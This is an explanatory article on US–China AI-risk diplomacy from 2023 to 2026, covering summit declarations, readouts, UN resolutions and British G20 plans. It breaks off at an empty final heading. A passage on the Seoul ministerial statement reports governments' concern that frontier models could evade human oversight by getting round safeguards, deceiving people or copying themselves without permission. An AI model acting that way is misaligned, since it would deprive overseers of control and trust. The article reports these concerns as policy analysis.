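# US–China commitments on AI risk: declarations, proposals and talks

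## What kinds of promise are at issue, and who makes them?

The United States and China build most of the world's frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023 their governments have tried to reach some understanding about its dangers at international summits, at the United Nations and face to face. They have signed some of the same texts and declined others. Their officials held one round of direct talks in Geneva in May 2024 and a second only in September 2026. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping had met in Beijing that May. They met again in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they expect to meet a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

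Governments treat frontier AI as a cross-border risk because a model built in one country can do harm in another. Criminals or terrorists may use a capable model for a cyberattack or for help with a weapon. A model may also do damage that nobody intended, either through an ordinary fault or because its operators can no longer correct or stop it, which specialists call loss of control. And armed forces that use AI to decide faster may escalate a crisis by mistake. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, explained how this could happen in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*: without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

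Rivalry makes all of this harder to manage. Noelle Camp and Michael Bachman of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, cite a common worry about an AI arms race in which governments and companies skimp on safety research to stay ahead. Their paper, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), is the fullest account of the talks up to early 2025. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who now leads the talks for Washington, describes their purpose more narrowly. In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he wants to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, which has been the Trump administration's name for AI since 2026 and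 does not imply a system that surpasses humans.

### From a readout to a treaty

The form of a promise determines what a state risks by breaking it. The forms that matter here are, roughly from weakest to strongest, the readout, the joint statement, the declaration, the General Assembly resolution, the memorandum and the treaty.

A readout is one government's published account of a meeting. It is not binding, and the other side need not have agreed to any of it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit is a typical example, with a title that credits Trump with "historic deals" for American workers, farmers and industry.

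In a joint statement, the two governments agree on the wording. Neither generally takes on a legal duty, but each can quote the text back at the other. El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that China and the Netherlands issued one in November 2026, in which their foreign ministers backed multilateral governance of military AI, with a role for the UN. Washington and Beijing have usually published separate accounts of their own talks on AI.

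A declaration is a text that governments endorse politically, often in large groups. It imposes no legal duties or penalties, so a signatory that ignores it suffers only a loss of reputation. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, along with 26 other countries.

UN General Assembly resolutions cover more countries because they address every member state, including those that had no part in the drafting, but they are still recommendations. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can decide the UN's budget and internal business, but it cannot order a government to change its AI policy.

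In a memorandum of understanding, two governments or ministries write down who will do what. Most memoranda create no legal duty either, but they rank higher here because they are specific. They can set out which office answers the telephone, which events call for a notification and how soon it is due. The American and Chinese defence ministries signed two in 2014, one on giving notice of major military activities and one on conduct when their ships and aircraft meet.

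A treaty creates legal duties. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. An agreement is binding if the parties meant it to be. In 1994, for example, the International Court of Justice held that the minutes of a meeting, signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia, were a binding agreement. Parties must carry out a treaty in good faith, and a serious breach by one can entitle the other to suspend it. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense also needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, though presidents conclude many binding agreements without it. Arms control treaties often add verification, which lets each side check that the other is complying.

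Nothing that the United States and China have agreed on AI meets that test. Bletchley is a declaration. The General Assembly's resolutions on AI are recommendations, including the March 2024 resolution that the United States sponsored and China co-sponsored, and the July 2024 resolution that China sponsored with American support. The rest reached the public through readouts and officials' remarks: the 2023 decision to hold talks, the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, and the results of the 2026 summits. The understanding on military AI that Bessent reported from Shenzhen appeared in no written statement after the talks, as VOA noted, so it does not meet the Vienna definition's requirement of written form. The vocabulary is also political. The White House wrote in May that Trump had "reached consensus" with Xi, and *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin on the September summit from the Chinese state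 news agency Xinhua, used the same noun. The bulletin had one sentence on the new incident channel, through which one government is to alert the other to a serious AI incident. It named no office to run the channel, no threshold for using it and no date for opening it.

Political promises are easy to drop. President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments would talk about AI, and delegations then met once. When Camp and Bachman finished their paper in April 2025, the new Trump administration had not said whether it would continue the talks, and it had no legal duty to continue them. Such promises can still be useful. A line for notifying the other side, which diplomats call a confidence-building measure, lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what either side may build. Two governments can set one up without a treaty.

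### How to read a readout

Each government drafts its readout alone, largely for its own public, and chooses what to leave out. A reader who has only one side's readout cannot tell what both governments agreed to from what that government only wanted.

The Beijing summit of May 2026 offers an example, from trade, of how the two governments' accounts can differ. Both accounts said that formal channels should manage commerce, but they diverged on the details of deals, on geopolitics and on the next steps for rare earth export controls, according to The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026). The White House fact sheet named rare earths, while China's main readout did not, according to CFR's *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*. The White House also adopted Xi's new phrase for the relationship, "constructive strategic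 stability", which The Asia Group read as a sign that Washington was working within Xi's framing.

Both governments reported a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents from the Washington summit in September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House also said the leaders had agreed on the name "super intelligence", but Xinhua used only "artificial intelligence".

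It is harder to establish what the two presidents agreed at Shenzhen, because the American and Chinese accounts differ. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", a line that Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) set beside Bessent's. Xinhua's line does not record an answer from Trump or mention the military. The two accounts share only support for human control in some form, which is much less than Bessent claimed.

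The word "first" can also mislead. China's Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry's spokesperson meant the first under the existing trade consultations. Officials had already held a dialogue on AI in Geneva more than two years earlier.

Press reports need the same care, since a headline can present an offer as an agreement. After Bessent's meeting with Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the alert system as an American proposal that Beijing had not yet accepted. The headline *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) attributed the proposal to both countries. Xinhua reported Chinese agreement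 only on 26 September, after the summit.

### Official and unofficial dialogue

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. In Track 1 talks, officials speak for their governments and can commit them. Track 2 talks bring together experts who hold no office, such as academics and retired officers. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and outside experts, with the officials usually attending in a private capacity.

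Between 2022 and the spring of 2024, experts from the two countries held eight Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues on AI, two of them specifically on the safety and governance of frontier models. Camp and Bachman take that count from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The longest-running series they describe is a Track 2 on AI in national security, which the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy had by then run for more than five years. Its participants have been publishing a glossary of AI terms in instalments so that both sides use the terms in the same way.

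A glossary matters because official negotiators need one too. Before the September 2026 talks, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two governments to try to agree on basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model" (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

Unofficial talks produce no binding or enforceable commitments. Camp and Bachman also find that most participants come from foreign policy or the military, with too few from industry and technical research. Camp and Bachman think these meetings are most useful as preparation for official talks and as a stopgap when official talks stop.

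### The offices that handle the matter

In 2024 AI was a matter for diplomats and security staff. Camp and Bachman list three bodies on the American side in Geneva: the National Security Council, which is the president's own foreign policy staff, the State Department and the Commerce Department. China sent a wider spread of agencies:

- the Ministry of Foreign Affairs;
- the Ministry of Science and Technology;
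- the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning;
- the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator;
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology;
- the Communist Party's Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission.

By 2026 economic officials in both governments had taken over the AI talks. According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters first reported the planned talks on 21 July, days after China's annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, and four Reuters sources said that Bessent would lead for the United States. His counterpart is He Lifeng, the vice premier who runs China's trade negotiations with Washington. The two men led the AI talks in September as part of the eighth round of those negotiations, alongside tariff cuts and a planned trade council, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话；第八轮经贸磋商达成了多项共识*. China's Foreign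 Ministry still speaks publicly for the policy. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that China was ready to keep communicating with Washington through the government dialogue on AI, and in the same answer he called for a central role for the UN, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

The move has a practical advantage, because trade negotiators meet often and have their leaders' attention, which a separate AI forum might struggle to get. But the September discussion did not cover export controls, the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and related technology to China, according to Stanciuc. The Commerce Department tightened those controls in November. It is also odd that a finance minister is the main public source for an understanding on military AI. The next round of talks, which Washington calls the SI Dialogue and Beijing calls the China–US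 AI dialogue, was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan published before that date.

### Chronology, October 2023 to November 2026

| Date | Event | Form |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | China publishes its Global AI Governance Initiative | Chinese policy paper |
| 1–2 November 2023 | The United States and China sign the Bletchley Declaration in Britain | Declaration |
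| November 2023 | China declines to join a US-led declaration on military AI | Declaration |
| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi, meeting at Woodside, California, agree to government talks on AI | Readouts |
| March 2024 | The General Assembly adopts a US-sponsored resolution on AI, which China co-sponsors | UN resolution |
| 14 May 2024 | Officials hold the first US–China government talks on AI, in Geneva | Readouts |
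| July 2024 | The General Assembly adopts a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI, with US support | UN resolution |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi agree that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons | Readouts |
| February 2025 | China signs the statement of the Paris AI summit; the United States does not | Declaration |
| July 2025 | China proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its seat in Shanghai | Chinese proposal |
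| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump makes a state visit to Beijing | Readouts |
| 21 July 2026 | Reuters reports plans for official talks on AI | Press report |
| 20 September 2026 | Bessent proposes an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York | US proposal |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Xi makes a state visit to the United States; the two sides agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Readouts |
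| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and discuss human control of AI | Readout and official's remarks |
| 27 November 2026 | Date reported in advance for the next round of the AI dialogue | Press report |

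## What did the two countries sign at the AI summits?

Since 2023 governments have held four large summits on AI, each of which produced at least one text for them to endorse: at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. The United States and China both signed declarations at the first and last summits. Of the two, only the United States signed in Seoul and only China signed in Paris. The New Delhi declaration is much vaguer about danger than the Bletchley one.

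### Bletchley, November 2023

The British government held the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, with about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. In its best-known sentence, the signatories saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in frontier models.

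*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, attributes the danger to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do not do what their makers want. The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said frontier systems could make disinformation worse. China signed this warning about control of AI six months before its officials first discussed the subject with American officials in Geneva.

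The declaration's promises were looser than its warning. The signatories agreed to identify the risks that worried all of them and build a shared scientific understanding of those risks. Each country would also build its own policies to match the risks, and the countries would collaborate "as appropriate". They accepted that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so Washington and Beijing could both keep their existing rules. The declaration has no deadline or reporting requirement.

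The second day produced something more concrete, a plan for governments to help test new models. The participants were the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the EU, together with American and European AI companies. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate their countries' frontier models before and after release. The tests would check for dangers to national security and public safety. Governments also planned to share results, where safe, with other countries where a model would be used.

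China is not on that list. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), all the countries present welcomed a scientific report on frontier AI led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but only "a number of countries" agreed to the testing.

China's science ministry said that Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui attended a ministerial meeting on Thursday, the summit's second day, The Japan Times (2023) reported. Britain had not listed China among the "like-minded" participants that day and would not explain why. Wu may have joined the digital ministers, who committed themselves to the Bengio report, and not the leaders and company executives who agreed the testing plan. *The AI Seoul Summit*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, supports that explanation, saying that the hosts of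 both the Bletchley and Seoul summits invited China only to the ministerial meeting. If so, China did not turn down the testing plan, since it was never asked to join.

Some participants at Bletchley went further and wanted developers to prove a model safe before releasing it. Several expected that voluntary promises would eventually need the force of law. The chair's summary left these ideas to later summits.

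### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, a week after the Geneva talks. Leaders met online on the first day, without China. At that session, ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration. The same group had agreed to the testing plan at Bletchley. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces the declaration and the summit's other texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

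Ministers met in person the next day, and this time China took part, according to *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. China is not listed among the 27 countries that, with the EU, adopted the ministers' statement.

That statement has the most specific language on danger of any summit text. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), the ministers described two ways in which a frontier model could pose a severe risk:

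- It could give meaningful help to terrorists or other non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons.
- It could evade human oversight, for instance by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

The ministers also planned to identify thresholds, the levels at which a model's risks would become severe without suitable safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Britain's closing announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, opened with this plan. The wording was still cautious, with ministers saying that they "recognize" a role in promoting credible outside evaluation and "plan" to share good practice.

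China's reasons for not signing can only be inferred. The Seoul statement refers to human rights, which Beijing often resists in international texts, but so does the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed. The Seoul statement also gives a large role to AI safety institutes, of which China then had no official equivalent, although it allowed for "other relevant institutions". The work on thresholds and outside evaluation was new since Bletchley, and the countries pursuing it most closely had twice met without China, so Beijing may have seen little reason to endorse their programme. Brazil and Ireland also signed at Bletchley but are missing from the Seoul list, though the EU took part on behalf of its members.

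Zhipu.ai, a Beijing firm, was one of 16 AI developers that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the opening day of the Seoul summit. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, also lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to the UK government's announcement, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would assess those risks.

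More firms joined later. The UK government updated its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the new signatories as Nvidia, Magic AI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai. That brought the number of Chinese signatories to three, but neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was among them.

These promises are in one respect stronger than anything the governments signed, since they include a condition under which a company must stop. But they are voluntary, and each company has a large say in setting its own limit. They also commit only the firms, not their governments, so it would be a stretch to count Zhipu's signature as a commitment by China.

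### Paris, February 2025

The American position had changed by the third summit, which France and India chaired on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump's return to office. Organisers called it the AI Action Summit, dropping "safety", which had been in Bletchley's title. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement, which China signed along with 57 other countries, the EU and the African Union, according to China Daily (2025).

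Signing the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) would have required little. It sets out six priorities, including wider access to AI, environmental sustainability and better coordination of international governance. It calls for AI to be safe and secure, but also open, inclusive, transparent and ethical. A note limits the statement to civilian uses of AI, in line with the earlier summits.

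Britain and the United States objected to the statement for different reasons. A British government spokesperson said that London agreed with much of it but found that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. Washington's reasons are clearest from Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. He said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and he cautioned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments.

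Signing gave China a chance to present itself as the more cooperative power, a benefit that had little to do with the content of the text, and China used the chance well. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing told the summit that his country was willing to work with others to safeguard security, share the achievements of AI and build "a community with a shared future for mankind", RTHK (2025) reported. That phrase is Xi's and appears in much of China's diplomacy. Chinese institutions also held a side event at the summit. Afterwards China Daily cited analysts who thought the American refusal made China's own Global AI Governance Initiative more relevant. Gong (2025), in *AI an Inclusive Tool for Global Development*, a commentary in China's official science newspaper, also contrasted China's signature with the American and British refusals.

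### New Delhi, February 2026

A year later, the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, the first summit text they had both endorsed since Bletchley. India's official release counted them among the declaration's 88 endorsers, according to *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted* (2026), a Press Trust of India report in ThePrint. Greater Kashmir (2026) also listed both countries as endorsers and quoted the release.

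Counts of the signatories vary slightly, though not in ways that affect the US or China. Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) gives 88 countries, but the official figure of 88 includes international organisations. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) breaks it down as 86 countries and two organisations. *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, an undated summary on the Indian information portal Vikaspedia, gives 91, presumably because others joined later.

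Participants expected the declaration on Friday, but it appeared late on Saturday 21 February, Fortune (2026) reported. Six of its seven themes concern the benefits of AI and who shares in them: access to computing resources, economic growth, science, social empowerment, skills and efficient systems. The seventh is "secure and trusted AI". The text also strongly emphasizes national sovereignty, according to NewsX (2026).

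The declaration says little about safety. The sentence Daily Sabah quoted calls "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI a foundation for public trust and for greater economic and social benefits. In that sentence, security matters chiefly because people will not adopt technology they distrust. Daily Sabah found no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities across borders.

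### How the language on severe risk changed

The table below sets out the main summit texts. None of them creates a legal duty.

| Text | Date | United States | China | What the participants undertook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | Signed | Signed | To study frontier risks together and build national policies |
| Bletchley testing plan | 2 November 2023 | Took part | Not listed | To develop government-backed testing of new models |
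| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | Signed | Not at the leaders' session | To cooperate on safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | Companies only | Companies only | To publish safety frameworks and hold back models that are too risky |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Signed | Attended, did not sign | To identify thresholds for severe risk |
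| Paris statement | 11 February 2025 | Refused | Signed | To pursue six broad priorities |
| New Delhi Declaration | 21 February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | To pursue voluntary initiatives under seven themes |

The language on severe risk became more specific between Bletchley and Seoul and then largely disappeared. At Bletchley, governments spoke of catastrophic harm in general terms. Six months later in Seoul, ministers used the milder word "severe" instead of "catastrophic", but they described specific ways a model could cause harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or copying itself without permission. They also wanted to know at what point a model becomes too dangerous.

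The Paris signatories took up none of this. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but the only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to information integrity. Their statement omits the thresholds that ministers had wanted in time for Paris. In New Delhi, none of the seven themes concerned catastrophic harm or loss of control, and the sentence Daily Sabah quoted has "secure" where the Paris statement had "safe, secure". Models became far more capable in the 27 months between Bletchley and New Delhi, so the softer wording is unlikely to reflect a reduction in the dangers.

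The language of the summit declarations weakened as the summits grew. Bletchley had 28 countries and New Delhi had 86, many of which had no frontier developers and were more interested in getting access to AI than in restraining it. A host that wants every country to sign will also tend to cut whatever any large country dislikes. By 2025 the United States disliked talk of regulation, and China had already declined in Seoul to sign up to thresholds that others were promoting.

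### Shared concern or convenience?

The US and China both warn of catastrophe, so when they sign the same declaration, it is presumably because they fear some of the same things, which would be a basis for further agreement. A more sceptical explanation is that each government signs when the host and wording suit it and signing requires little of it, in which case its signature reveals little about its fears. Both explanations fit the declarations that both governments signed, so the refusals are better evidence of which is right.

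The American record in 2025 and 2026 is the best evidence for the sceptical explanation. The Trump administration refused to sign the Paris statement, which hardly mentioned severe risks and placed no burden on signatories, so its level of concern about those risks does not obviously explain the refusal. A year later it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which offered no more on safety. The host had changed, and there was more in the new text about sovereignty and voluntary action. Stronger models may also have made the administration more worried by then, but a more worried government would probably have pressed for a stricter text.

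China's missing signature in Seoul is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. If concern had led China to sign at Bletchley, the clearer account of the same dangers in Seoul should have appealed to it even more. But the hosts had left China out of the leaders' session, and a government can fear a danger while disliking the group that proposes to deal with it. The testing plan at Bletchley isn't evidence either way, since China apparently wasn't invited to join it. The separate summits on military AI offer a better comparison. China attended one in Seoul in September 2024 but opted out of its non-binding blueprint, "likely for strategic reasons", according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024).

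A missing signature does not necessarily mean that a government dismisses AI risk. Britain had organised the Bletchley summit and done more than most governments to put frontier risks on the agenda, but it declined to sign the Paris statement, partly because it thought the text did too little on national security.

There is still some evidence of shared concern. Both Washington and Beijing accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, though a government that only wanted to take part could have held out for milder wording. Both also welcomed the Bengio report, which was to have an advisory panel with members from the participating countries. This is a modest but real basis for cooperation. On balance, convenience explains the pattern of signatures better than concern does, but the Bletchley text shows that neither government found the warning itself objectionable in 2023, when the United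 States had a different administration.

### Britain's plan for the G20

The UK is making the next attempt to get both governments to endorse a single text. It takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in December 2026 and will host the group's leaders in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the leaders to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at that meeting.

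The idea was public by 22 September, when *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Politico, reported that Burnham would use the presidency to seek a global agreement, with Britain as an honest broker. Burnham gave some details on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Standard, 2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had just warned in a letter that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, though its experts called themselves "highly uncertain". A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, which Burnham believed AI had assisted, added to the urgency.

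He proposed four guardrails, which his office listed in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

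The first and last of these would fit easily into any of the earlier declarations. Independent checks would be harder to include because they resemble the outside evaluation in the Seoul statement that China did not sign. The American administration, which opposes new international institutions, would also have to accept them. The G20 works by consensus, so either government could block a text. On 1 September, *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that a White House official had said Washington would press the group's members not to set up new AI oversight bodies.

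British officials seem to have designed their plan around that resistance. According to a Politico analysis, which the Greek news site Enikos reported in detail on 4 December, some in the British government favour two stages. The first would introduce technical standards, many of them already under discussion, that AI companies could largely supervise themselves. The second would be a formal global agreement on regulation, which Politico expected the United States, China or both to resist. Both countries are more likely to sign up to the standards, which would require little of either government and no new body.

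Expectations are low for the Miami summit on 14 and 15 December. The Americans have not scheduled a separate session on technology, and British officials plan to promote the four guardrails in private. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate for British prime ministers at the G20, told Politico he expected something very general in Miami, perhaps a speech, with detailed talks only in 2027. The negotiators' first meetings, in December or January and then in March, usually settle what the leaders will try to agree. Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late for the world to agree on safeguards. One of his Labour MPs called the British approach a mess and said the Chinese and American governments had no idea what Britain wanted from the G20.

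## What have they agreed to at the United Nations and in APEC?

In 2024 the United States and China each led a resolution on AI that the UN General Assembly adopted, and each backed the other's. Since then the Trump administration has rejected any central role for the UN in governing AI, while China has kept asking for one. The two governments still endorse the same texts in APEC, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum of 21 economies, but those texts are mostly about growth.

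### The two resolutions of 2024

The American resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), came first. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024. China was one of its 123 co-sponsors, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

The resolution is mainly about how governments should handle AI at home. It encourages them to develop "regulatory and governance approaches and frameworks" (IISD, *UNGA steers use of safe, secure, trustworthy AI for sustainable development*, 2024), and says they should also protect personal data and monitor AI for risks. The whole resolution stresses human rights, from a system's design to its use (UN DESA, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). In its firmest passage, it calls on states to stop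 using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law.

The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, introduced the resolution by warning that AI poses "existential, universal challenges", according to SC Magazine's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*. She gave the less extreme example of deepfakes that could undermine political debate.

China's resolution followed on 1 July, also without a vote and with more than 140 sponsors. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) deals with the gap between countries that can build and use AI and those that cannot. Among other things, it asks:

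- richer countries to share knowledge, train people and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms";
- all countries to widen access to infrastructure and skills, and to consider many languages when training large language models;
- the Secretary-General to report on the particular difficulties of developing countries, without extra money for the work.

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, called the two texts complementary, describing the American one as "more general" and his own as about capacity-building. They also overlap. The American text resolved to bridge digital divides, according to the United Nations, and the Chinese one calls for AI that is safe, secure and trustworthy and that respects human rights. But the Chinese text covers danger only briefly, acknowledging "potential risks and challenges" from improper or malicious use and from missing safeguards before moving on to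 development.

A more pointed clause in the resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Ten days before the vote, the US Treasury had proposed limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, and Fu told reporters that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment. The United States supported the resolution anyway. Doing so carried little risk, because the clause names no country and the resolution is only a recommendation.

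Fu also said that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance. The resolution supports the UN "playing a central and coordinating role in international development cooperation", but on governance it calls only for developing countries to have a real voice in international forums. The United States therefore supported the text without endorsing China's main institutional demand.

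Both resolutions leave out military uses, and the Chinese text says that it "does not touch" them. Fu said he would welcome a separate resolution on the subject, and the Assembly has since dealt with military AI in other texts.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

China's resolution referred to two forthcoming documents, the final report of a UN advisory body on AI and the Global Digital Compact. UN members adopted the compact in September 2024, while Biden was president. In it, they committed to creating a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments to discuss AI governance. The Assembly created both on 26 August 2025, again without a vote.

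The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government representatives. No country may have more than two members. The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and publishes a summary report each year. The report is to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can warn governments about a growing danger but cannot tell them how to respond. The panel does not test frontier models itself and has no right to demand information from companies.

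Governments and others discuss such findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Like the panel, the Dialogue covers only civilian AI. The Assembly set the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

The consensus broke in February 2026, when the Assembly voted 117 to 2, with two abstentions, to appoint the panel's members from a list the Secretary-General had put forward. China and most American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel still has two American and two Chinese members, because scientists do not need their government's approval to serve.

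In explaining its vote on the panel's membership, the American delegation went beyond the Secretary-General's choice of members and objected to the panel itself. It called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence, and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. Washington had let the Assembly create the panel six months earlier.

The Geneva meeting could not settle this disagreement, because the Assembly's resolution provides for a summary by the meeting's two co-chairs rather than a declaration that governments negotiate line by line. The summary can record that many speakers wanted common standards, but it does not commit any government, including those that spoke in favour. The result of the first Global Dialogue is therefore formally weaker than the Bletchley Declaration, which had signatories.

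### The American case against global governance

South Korea convened a Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He repeated the point in New Delhi in February 2026, at the summit whose declaration his government endorsed.

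American officials have given several reasons for opposing global regulation of AI. Vance made an economic argument in Paris, and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) summarised Trump's message in Shenzhen in much the same way. Kratsios made a political argument, saying that nations should stay sovereign and independent and that central control over AI could itself become a tool of tyranny. The delegation in New York added in February that authoritarian governments might gain influence over an international body and use it to spread their own model of surveillance. Trump has also said repeatedly that existing American law is enough to deal with the technology, according to Sky News Arabia (2026).

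At the APEC leaders' meeting on 19 November 2026, which Xi chaired, Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," and added that the United States would not allow it, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He also called the technology "almost completely good" and said that its "bad elements" needed very careful management.

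The objection fits poorly with the bodies the UN has set up, because a panel that may not prescribe anything and a forum that ends in a summary cannot control or stifle a company. The better argument for the American vote is that such bodies can lead to treaties. The UN's climate panel also began, in 1988, as a group of scientists reviewing research, and governments signed a climate treaty four years later. An administration determined never to join an AI treaty has some reason to oppose the first step. But this argument would also count against the New Delhi Declaration and most other international texts on AI, and Washington has not been consistent about those.

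The administration has supported some international work on AI. The day before Kratsios spoke in 2025, Trump told the General Assembly that he wanted to use AI to verify compliance with the treaty that bans biological weapons, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive part. In September 2026 his government agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel with China. The administration has consistently preferred arrangements between governments that Washington can shape directly and leave when it likes.

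### China's case for the United Nations

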